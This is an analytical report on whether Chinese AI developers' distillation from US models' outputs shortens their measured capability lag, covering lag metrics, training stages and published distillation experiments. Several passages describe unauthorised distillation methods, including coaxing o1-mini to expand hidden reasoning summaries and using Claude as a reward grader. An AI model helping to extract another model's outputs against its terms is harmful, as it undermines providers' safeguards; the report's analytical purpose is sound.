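# Distillation from US AI models and the measured lag of Chinese AI

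## How China's lag is measured and how distillation could distort its meaning

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers everywhere do it, often to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. It has become a point of dispute between the United States and China because Chinese language models keep matching American ones some months after the American models are released, and US companies and officials say this speed comes partly from training on American models' outputs. The main American companies are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), and the main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM).

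In November 2026, a person familiar with Z.ai's plans said that safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If US companies can slow a Chinese developer by preventing distillation of their models, claims that China is a certain number of months behind need more interpretation than they usually get.

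### What the student learns from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In the classic form of distillation the student trains on those probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 1%, and spread the rest over everything else. Training then adjusts the student's parameters, the numbers inside the model, until its own probabilities q come close to the teacher's p. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

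Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the developer averages the result over many positions in many texts. The 7% for Sydney is useful here. It carries information about which wrong answers are near misses, and a plain correct answer does not.

An outsider rarely gets those probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access through an API, a paid interface that lets software send requests to a model and receive its answers, which are mostly just text, such as "Canberra". A developer can still collect many exchanges, each consisting of a request and its reply, and train a student to reproduce the replies. Training then minimises −log q(y), where y is the token the teacher produced. Averaged over unlimited samples from the teacher, this quantity has the same minimum as the formula above. Text bought through an API therefore gives a noisier estimate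 of the same target, and the buyer pays for every sample.

In the dispute between the US and China, "distillation" nearly always means training a model on text that a developer obtains from a teacher model through an API or a consumer app. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the teacher model's terms of use.

A teacher model can also help without supplying any text for the student to copy. A developer can ask it which of two answers is better, or use it to filter bad pages out of a training corpus. Some of the teacher's judgement still reaches the student, as a score or a yes or no for each item.

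How a developer can use a teacher's text depends on the stage of training. The developer first trains a model to predict a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning later trains the model to reproduce example answers, which can come from paid experts, the developer's own models or a teacher, so bought answers can be used directly at this stage. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and receives a reward for good ones. This doesn't require bought answers, though a teacher can judge the attempts and assign the rewards. The most valuable text to buy would be reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, because they contain the steps as well as the result. US companies now mostly hide these traces or return only a summary.

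### From a chart to a number of months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. On a chart of ECI against release date that includes only models that set a national record when they came out, each country's record rises in steps.

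For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and counts back to the last day on which the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag is the average of these gaps. With data up to December 2025, it was seven months, and the individual gaps ranged from four to 14 months. The longest was the gap behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

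In December 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was 145.28, from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3 had beaten that by more than a point in April, with 146.76, so the lag was about eight months. It was also growing by a day every day, because the chart shows Chinese developers' progress only when they release a model. The measured lag is therefore near its low just after a big Chinese release and near its high just before one.

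Headlines often give the gap in scores rather than in time. The Next Web (2026) reported in April, from a Stanford study, that 2.7% separated the two countries' best models. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record, which is consistent with the April figure only if the two use different scales. Percentages like these give little indication of how far behind China is in time. In Epoch's data for spring 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.22, a difference of 6.6 points, or about 4%. Epoch AI calculated that the US-led frontier has climbed 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, 6.6 points is nearly six months of progress. It would be more than a year at the six points a year that Epoch found for models without reasoning.

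The scores are uncertain. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 came out ten days apart in December 2025, and Epoch has since recalculated both scores. The ranges in brackets are Epoch's 90% intervals.

| Model | ECI, data to December 2025 | ECI, recalculated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 (148.77–157.16) | 153.72 (150.93–161.15) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.60 (140.97–147.18) | 146.46 (143.27–152.46) |

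The two intervals narrowly miss each other in the older calculation and overlap in the newer one. Errors in the scores tend to be correlated, because a change in how the index weighs a benchmark shifts many models' scores at once. Differences between models' scores are therefore easier to estimate than the scores themselves, so the overlap is weaker evidence of a tie than it looks.

The intervals do make the lag in months imprecise. With the American scores held fixed, moving DeepSeek-V3.2's score from one end of its older interval to the other varies its lag on release day across almost the whole range of plausible answers. At the bottom, the model falls short of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, so the lag is more than eleven months. At the top, the model is level with Grok 4, from July 2025, and only GPT-5, from August, is clearly ahead, so the lag is just under four months.

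### Four months, seven months, eight months

In May 2026 Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch published a newer figure, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced as a lag of four months. It compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones, so it does not show that China's lag shrank from seven months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but Alibaba keeps some of its best closed, and the open-weight group also includes American and European models.

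The matching rule changed as well. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and recomputed every score. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with a past leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This lenient rule gave a lag of four months, which rose to six when the open-weight model's best-estimate score had to be strictly higher. The vertical gap over the same period averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), or almost seven months of frontier progress at 14 points a year. The four-month figure therefore depends considerably on the matching rule. Epoch's previous measurement of open-weight models, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap had grown slightly on this series.

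Emberson and Edwards also gave two reasons to think four months is too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the leading closed developers do not release everything they have.

DeepSeek gave its own estimate in the April 2026 technical report for its V4 model, which says that it "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months", in a passage quoted by Willison. DeepSeek based this on standard reasoning benchmarks, where V4 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, then four to five months old, and fell marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were about two months old. The estimate deserves some credence because DeepSeek was conceding that it is behind, and by more than its test results strictly required. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the gap felt larger still, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals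 a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* called the figure broadly consistent with a seven-month American lead.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested DeepSeek V4 and estimated its lag at about eight months. CAISI (2026) used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Fitting this formula to all the results at once places every model on one scale, where a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so the American model had about twelve times the odds. Among older models, V4 most resembled GPT-5, from eight months earlier.

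The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. That possibility is reasonable to consider, since CAISI is a US agency that grades Chinese products. However, CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, and its estimate of an eight-month lag is close to the seven months Epoch estimated using a different method.

American officials had been taking comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But in Moonshot's own published results, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary, unofficial ECI score was exactly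 on the existing Chinese trend line. The measured lag falls on the day a record-setting model is released, and most of the excitement about K3 seems to reflect that effect.

Later estimates for single skills have been similar. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government institute's finding that the best open models were four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, also on cyber, and about seven months for open-weight models on a visual test involving IKEA furniture assembly. Most careful outside estimates from 2026 fall between four and eight months.

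### What the months would be without the teacher

All of these figures estimate the measured lag, which is the number of months between a US model reaching a score and the first Chinese model reaching it. The counterfactual lag is what the measured lag would have been if Chinese developers had had no access to the outputs of US models and everything else, including their chips, their staff and the research they read, had stayed the same. The difference between the two is the number of months by which distillation shortens the lag. Nobody can observe the counterfactual lag, so any estimate of it has to rest on indirect evidence.

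Epoch's chart could show two Chinese developers as equally far behind, at six months, even if only one of them had relied on distillation. One might have trained entirely on its own data, while the other trained heavily on Claude's answers and would otherwise be 18 months behind.

For many purposes, a measure of the lag does not need to separate distilled abilities from others, because an ability learned from a teacher model works as well as any other. A hospital choosing a model needs to know what each one can do now, and a security agency may need to know when a given hacking skill will be available in a model that is free to download.

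The measured lag can mislead readers who treat it as a measure of independent ability. A steady seven-month lag could mean that Chinese developers advance independently at the same speed as US developers but started later. It could also mean that they depend on distilling US models, which they can do only once those models are available. The two cases would look alike on a chart for years, until access to US models ended. Even then, the lag would not immediately reach what it would have been without distillation, because developers would keep the models they had trained and the answers they had stored. If distillation had mattered much, the lag would move towards that value over the following releases.

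The newest estimate of the lag came with a forecast of this sort. In internal discussions in October 2026, DeepSeek researchers put the gap at about three to six months and thought it could widen to nine if distillation became impossible, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that summarised The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Taken at face value, the forecast implies that losing access to US outputs could add three to six months to the lag. The figure is second-hand and nobody has published the reasoning behind it, but the researchers presumably know what goes into DeepSeek's models, which outsiders do not. The forecast is related to the counterfactual lag but differs from it, because it concerns a future loss of access, while the counterfactual lag assumes that Chinese labs never had access.

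The counterfactual removes only American outputs, not American hardware. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with the help of Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, as Parekh also relayed, and a developer could avoid distillation entirely and still depend on such chips. The national lag is also determined by the leading Chinese developers, whose models are at or near the top Chinese score. If distillation lifts a weaker company from two years behind to one, that may matter a great deal to its customers and competitors, but it does not change the national lag.

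Inflated test scores are a separate problem, though people often confuse the two. If a model does better on public benchmarks than in real use, the true lag is longer than the measured one, because the model has not reached the level its score implies. DeepSeek V4 shows how large the effect can be. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put it level with US models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with one that was eight months old. Distillation may also contribute to inflation, but the remedies differ. Tests with questions that no developer has seen can correct an inflated score, but they cannot measure how much of a real ability came from a teacher model, because a model that learned to solve a problem from Claude's answers will solve a new one of the same type just as a model that learned alone would.

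## Why training on another model's outputs could shorten a lag, and what limits it

A developer trying to match a new model learns that a capability is possible, finds a method for producing it, builds the training data, trains the model, and tests and releases it. A teacher model's outputs greatly speed up some of these steps and barely speed up others, so the number of months they save depends on how long each step would otherwise take.

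### Where the months go

Once an American company announces a breakthrough, other labs learn almost immediately that it is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which this knowledge leads other labs to work hard to reproduce the breakthrough. The effect doesn't require distillation, so it doesn't contribute to the difference between the measured and the counterfactual lag.

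Finding a method takes longer, but developers often find one quickly without a teacher model. A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies had their own within months.

A teacher's outputs can help a little with method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes developers asking a model to improve reasoning, or to grade an answer and explain its criteria in full. The replies contain hints about how the teacher approaches a problem, but not its training schedule or the software that keeps thousands of chips busy.

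A teacher model saves the most time in building training data. American companies pay vendors, who pay engineers and consultants to write and grade examples. Wildeford and Bearman point out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that a teacher can write many of the same examples, clean and score existing text, and rank pairs of answers, all of which is otherwise slow and expensive. The saving may be larger in China. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after visits to most of the leading Chinese labs, says the country has no comparable data industry. It argues that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot need distillation most, because Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on data from their other businesses.

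In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open American models, says he thinks a teacher model is most useful when a developer is moving a model into a new domain. The developer collects some prompts, gets a frontier model to answer them and uses the answers for a first round of supervised fine-tuning. But good prompts, he says, are often the hardest thing to get. Strong teachers' answers also sometimes make a student model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand, so the developer has to spend some of the time it saved working out how to use them.

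Training, testing and release take about as long as before.

### A ten-month lag, with invented numbers

Suppose an American company releases a model with a new skill, and a Chinese developer working alone would need ten months to match it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Work | Months without a teacher | Months with a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that the skill is possible | 0 | 0 |
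| Finding a method | 1 | 1 |
| Building training data | 5 | 1 |
| Training | 3 | 3 |
| Testing and release | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **6** |

The lag falls by four months. Buying more answers could remove at most one more, because data building takes only a month now. Even if the teacher's replies also gave away the whole method, the developer would still need four months for training, testing and release. That is the floor in this example, and it starts from the day the developer can first send requests to the teacher. If the American company publishes its scores and opens the API two months later, the six-month lag becomes seven. (It doesn't become eight, because the developer can work on the method while it waits.)

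Real developers start work before the teacher model is released. If the developer in this example had guessed where the field was going and begun three months before the American release, it would have finished seven months after the release on its own, or five months after with the teacher's outputs. Distillation would then have saved two months rather than four. A developer that starts early in the right direction therefore gains less from distillation than one that starts only after the release.

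Training can also be done in stages. A developer can train a base model in advance on ordinary text, or use someone else's, and need the teacher's answers only near the end. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays an explanation from people in the field that DeepSeek openly releases a near-frontier base model and other Chinese companies close the remaining gap with further training. If two of the three training months were already done, the floor would be two months. The lag would then be eight months without a teacher and four with one, so distillation would still save four months, which is now half the lag.

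The floor also applies only to skills that a developer copies from a particular teacher model. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late for Kimi K3 to have been trained on its outputs, yet K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own results. Training on older American models' outputs may have helped K3 a lot, but distillation from Fable 5 probably doesn't explain those 12 results.

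### Whether a copier can lead

That result would surprise the many people who think a copier can never get ahead. The newsletter Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects) says a student model can never be more capable than its teacher, and suggests half-seriously that allowing some distillation might be a good way to keep a competitor behind.

Pure imitation aims only to match the teacher model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a student and its teacher is zero when their probabilities are identical, so a student that gave a right answer where the teacher gave a wrong one would do worse on this measure. Developers also can't copy a model until they can query it. In *Open models recap*, a conversation with Lambert, Brand expects American companies to restrict their best models more and more, with Anthropic's Mythos as an example in cybersecurity. Epoch AI considers three ways for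 a developer with less computing power to compete: inventing its own methods, reproducing other companies' methods, and training on their models' outputs. It thinks only invention offers a chance of overtaking the frontier.

The newsletter essay *America First* notes that people who worry about China overtaking the US during an American slowdown sometimes also say that Chinese progress comes from American models. If Chinese developers could advance only by copying American models, they couldn't take the lead, and slowing American models would slow Chinese ones too, without any need for a treaty.

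A student can outperform its teacher if the developer filters the teacher's answers before training on them. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of maths problem in 30% of attempts. A developer can ask it each problem ten times, check the results and keep only the correct ones. If the attempts are independent, the developer will get at least one correct solution for 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, of the problems. (In practice a model's failures cluster on the same problems, so the true figure would be lower.) The student then trains on solutions that are much better than the teacher's average. *Can Students Beyond the Teacher?* (2025) used a related approach, filtering out the teacher's errors and correcting them, to get a student past its teacher. These methods need an independent way to check answers, which usually exists for maths and code but not for essays.

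A developer can also use several teachers. A student that learned code from the best coding model and maths from the best maths model could beat both overall without beating either at its own subject. The developer can also combine distillation with reinforcement learning. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student trained this way matched its 8-billion-parameter teacher on mathematics.

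Lambert's favourite example is Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, which was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes much of this to good internal distillation from Opus. Lambert argues that saying Chinese models could never pass the US frontier because they distil is like saying Sonnet could never beat Opus. The comparison is suggestive but not very close, because Anthropic has full access to its own models, including unreleased ones. If Sonnet was distilled from an unreleased Opus, it may have passed only the older Opus that the public could use.

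A student model can also beat its teacher and still trail the frontier, because the frontier advances while the student trains. Epoch measured a gain of 14 ECI points a year for recent frontier models. At that rate, a student that needs six months has to beat its teacher by 7 points to match the newest American model.

If American progress stopped, how far China got would depend on what its developers have besides distillation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate capabilities that come from domestic chips, talent and data from those that come from the US. The US sources they list are distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and purchased training environments. Only the capabilities that come from distillation have to wait for a US model's outputs to train on.

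### What reinforcement learning leaves for the student to do

Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log q(y) on the teacher's text. Reinforcement learning uses the same quantity, with q again the student's probabilities, but on different text. The student writes an attempt y itself, something scores the attempt with a reward r(y), and training moves the student's parameters in the direction

average of r(y) · ∇ log q(y), with y drawn from q,

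where ∇ log q(y) is the change in parameters that would make the attempt more likely. In practice developers usually subtract the average reward first, so that better-than-average attempts become more likely and the rest less likely. If a model tries a programming problem 16 times and four attempts pass the tests, it becomes more likely to write something like those four.

Reinforcement learning averages over what the student model itself would write, including the mistakes it tends to make. The student might never have produced any of Claude's solutions. Developers can reuse somewhat outdated attempts, or mix in a few from elsewhere with a correction, but the method works badly when most of the text comes from a very different model. According to Interconnects, generating attempts takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and another model's text can't replace this step.

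Reinforcement learning now makes up much of the training that follows the base model. According to a summary by Lambert, Z.ai gave GLM-5 one stage of supervised fine-tuning, then three of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic tasks and general use. Lambert concludes that distillation matters less than it did when supervised fine-tuning contributed more to final performance.

A teacher can still make reinforcement learning possible where it would otherwise fail. A model that solves a type of problem once in 10,000 tries will almost never succeed in 16 attempts, so every attempt gets the same score and the model has nothing to learn from. If training on a few thousand of the teacher's solutions raises its success rate to one in 20, 16 attempts will include at least one success 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). The student still has to make all the attempts itself. A developer gains most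 from this in domains where its model still fails almost every time, and following developers are in that position more often than leading ones.

In some newer methods, the teacher assigns a probability to each token of the student's own attempt, so the student gets a signal at every token instead of one score at the end. These methods need the teacher's probabilities, which makes an open-weight teacher, or one of the developer's own models, more practical than an American API.

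### Tasks and grades

By contrast, Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that distillation has become more valuable as reinforcement learning has grown, because Chinese labs can use frontier models as teachers instead of building reinforcement learning environments from scratch. An environment is a task together with the software the model works in and a way to score the result.

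Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that DeepSeek tried a version of this by having Claude grade answers against written criteria and using its grades as rewards for reinforcement learning.

Lambert replies that a frontier API is too expensive and too slow to grade a large run. Such a run can involve tens of millions of attempts, and Lambert recalled 20 to 40 million for the American company Thinking Machines. The expense may be less of an obstacle than Lambert suggests. Stratechery lists OpenAI's Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, grading 30 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each, with a 500-token verdict on each, would cost about $8 million. A company training a model with trillions of parameters could perhaps afford that.

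Speed and secrecy look like bigger problems. The student's chips would have to wait for grades from a service that could cut the developer off at any moment. The run would also take 30 million exchanges, nearly twice the 16 million that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies combined. DeepSeek's share was about 150,000, which would have covered less than 1% of such a run even if all of them had been grades.

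A small number of grades can be more useful than this suggests, because the developer can train its own grader on them and run it on its own chips. Lambert thinks DeepSeek was probably doing something like that, or running a small experiment. The Frontier Model Forum describes another method, in which the developer trains a model to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, then rewards the student for answers that the model classifies as the teacher's. In both cases, the developer buys a limited amount of text and uses it to create a reward that it can apply to millions of attempts.

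Thompson's argument is stronger for tasks than for grades. If the student makes 16 attempts at each task, 30 million attempts require fewer than two million tasks, and the developer can reuse those tasks for its next model. The tasks have to be hard for the student and difficult to cheat on, and Lambert says frontier data research now consists mostly of producing them. But a task that is hard for a student well behind the frontier may be routine for Claude. A leading developer would benefit less, because most of the tasks Claude can write are already fairly easy for its model. Distillation therefore probably helps with reinforcement learning, mainly by supplying materials such as tasks, and probably helps developers that are behind more than those in the lead.

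### Buying text in place of chips

The student's attempts require computing, and Chinese developers are short of chips. ARI's *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that funding was never the company's problem, but export controls on advanced chips were. A company that has money but can't buy enough chips can spend some of that money on another model's outputs. When it sends Claude a request, the chips that serve Claude generate the answer, which also reflects the computing used to train Claude.

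Interconnects calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" and says accessing a banned API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up. It also carries less financial risk, because the buyer pays as it goes. A Reuters review of Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), also describes using American outputs as partly a way to offset the chip curbs. The think tank CNAS (2026) lists distillation alongside smuggled chips, remote access to foreign hardware and espionage as ways for China to keep up.

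Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* says that limited computing power holds Chinese labs back, and that they have stayed close through distillation and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, since it sells the outputs being distilled. Lambert opposes a crackdown on distillation and thinks its effect on the lag is modest, but he agrees that API access stands in for scarce chips. His agreement makes that point easier to believe than Anthropic's claim about how much distillation matters.

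Buying another model's outputs saves a developer the chips it would have used to generate and clean data, but the developer still needs chips for training and for the student model's own attempts. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing needed for a given level of ability several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy. It doubts that this makes up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

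Chinese chips may ease the part of the computing shortage that a teacher model can't. Brand thinks they are especially useful for inference, which means running a model rather than adjusting its parameters. Generating attempts is inference, so a developer could use domestic chips for that and keep its Nvidia chips for updating the model. Without something like that, tighter chip controls would make the outputs of American models more attractive to buy but leave Chinese developers with less computing to build on them.

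## Experiments on what a student gains from a stronger teacher

Researchers can measure what a teacher's outputs add to one particular student. They test the student, train it on the outputs and test it again. If the student scores b before training and s afterwards, and the teacher scores t, then training has closed this share of the gap between them:

(s − b) / (t − b)

A student that goes from 20% to 50% when its teacher scores 60% has closed three quarters of the gap with its teacher. Some of the best-known experiments leave out the student's starting score, which makes their headline results hard to interpret.

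### Copying ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months several groups had fine-tuned small open models on its answers. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims.

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained student models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The students were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 billion and 13 billion. Crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

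On standard benchmarks, by contrast, training on the conversations never improved the students' scores and sometimes lowered them. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), Natural Questions (factual questions on topics Wikipedia covers) and HumanEval (short programming problems). Adding more conversations didn't help, but using a larger base model did.

The raters had missed this because the students had learned to write like ChatGPT. When the team asked ChatGPT and one of the students how two reinforcement learning methods differ, both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the student's was completely wrong.

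Imitation worked better in the study when it targeted a single benchmark. The team had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions. Students trained on these improved a lot on that benchmark and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy, although training on a much larger set of general conversations had not improved scores on it. A developer that wants one skill, such as fixing software, can therefore gain much more from a teacher by asking only about that skill.

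It's doubtful how much of the negative result carries over to 2026, because the students were weak and ChatGPT's answers contained little of the reasoning behind them. The amount of data has also grown. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, more than 200 times the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues used.

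### What reasoning traces changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, the first versions of o1, and hid their reasoning traces. A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University first tried to produce similar traces by searching through many possible solution paths, which takes a lot of computing, and then found a way that took less. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), o1-mini showed users a summary of its reasoning, and the group prompted it to expand the summary into something like the full trace.

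Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) described the result of training a student model on o1's solutions in *O1 Replication Journey*, ten weeks after o1 came out. The student was Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba. They first trained it on existing solutions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in more detail, then on tens of thousands of long solutions from o1. They tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students that sets 30 problems a year, and on MATH-500, which has 500 somewhat easier problems.

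| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5% |
| Distilled student | 13 of 30 | 87.2% |
| o1-mini | 21 of 30 | 90.0% |

According to the paper's subtitle, the student surpassed o1-preview, but its lead on AIME was one problem, which could easily be luck. It also remained well behind its teacher, o1-mini. The paper gives no score for the student before training. The group had chosen that model because it was already very good at mathematics, so the traces may account for much less of its performance than the table suggests.

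The same paper does give scores before and after for a second student, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The group trained it on 10,750 examples drawn from the same mathematical traces, in English and Chinese, and tested it on other subjects. Its scores on two sets of open-ended questions rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. Its factual accuracy stayed at about 10.5% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and fell from 69.1% to 62.7% on a general test of facts in Chinese. This looks similar to the Berkeley team's finding. Training on mathematical reasoning improved how the model answered but didn't teach it new facts about other subjects.

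Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) used far less data in *s1*. They began with 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and picked 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote a reasoning trace for each. The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained for 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

Before training, the student solved 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. After training on 1,000 traces, it solved 15. Its teacher solved 18, so the training closed 70% of the gap. The published headline score is 17 because the team also used budget forcing, in which software adds the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop, so that it keeps working. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats budget forcing as separate from the fine-tuning. Budget forcing needs no teacher, so the two extra problems shouldn't count as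 a gain from distillation.

A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics. The most likely explanation is that the student had already learned what it needed from Alibaba's training, and the traces taught it to work for longer, check its steps and go back when something failed. If so, s1 shows how quickly a teacher can bring out an ability that a student nearly has, but it is much weaker evidence about abilities the student lacks.

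The team also varied the data. A student trained on all 59,000 questions solved 16 problems, only one more than the student trained on the chosen 1,000. A student trained on 1,000 questions picked at random solved 11. The choice of questions mattered more than their number, at least for this student and this test. The number of exchanges a developer bought may therefore be a poor guide to how much it gained from them.

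A better teacher also seems to help. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the team's later release, s1.1, which kept the same questions but replaced Gemini's traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. By the team's own figures, the new student did no better on AIME 2024, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 59.6% to 63.6%. It also solved 9 of the 15 problems in the first half of AIME 2025, up from 4 for the old student, which is a large improvement but on very few problems.

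### With a teacher and without one

None of these experiments compares distillation with what a developer would otherwise have done. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 comes closer. DeepSeek took the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and trained one copy on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, roughly 600,000 of them involving reasoning. It trained another copy without a teacher, using reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. All figures in the table are percentages, and LiveCodeBench is a set of recent programming problems.

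| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's outputs | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The copy with a teacher scored higher on every test, by 17 points on LiveCodeBench and nearly 26 on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning alone may not bring a small model to the same level, even with enormous computing power. For a company with a mid-sized model and few chips, these results are a strong argument for distillation.

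This argument is weaker for a leading developer. R1 became good enough to teach because DeepSeek had applied reinforcement learning to a much larger base model, with 671 billion parameters. A larger model succeeds more often at the start of reinforcement learning, so the result for the 32-billion-parameter model probably understates how well the method would work for such a developer. DeepSeek wrote that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

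The paper also gives some idea of how the result depends on the student's size. DeepSeek trained Qwen models of several sizes on the same 800,000 examples. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, the 7-billion one 55.5%, the 14-billion one 69.7% and the 32-billion one 72.6%. The smallest student couldn't make full use of the material, while roughly doubling the size from 14 to 32 billion added only about three points. But these scores were measured after training, and the larger students probably started higher, so the figures don't show which student gained most.

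Alibaba's May 2025 report on its Qwen3 models compares different ways of using a teacher. Alibaba first trained an 8-billion-parameter student on fixed outputs from larger Qwen3 models, a method that anyone with API access could imitate. It then trained the student further, either through ordinary reinforcement learning or by having a larger Qwen3 model give feedback on each token of the student's own attempts.

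| Training of the 8B student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | Chip-hours for the added stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed teacher outputs | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Then teacher feedback on its own attempts | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Teacher feedback produced better scores than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computing. It also slightly widened the range of problems the student could solve. Before this training, the student solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning left that number unchanged, while teacher feedback raised it to 28.

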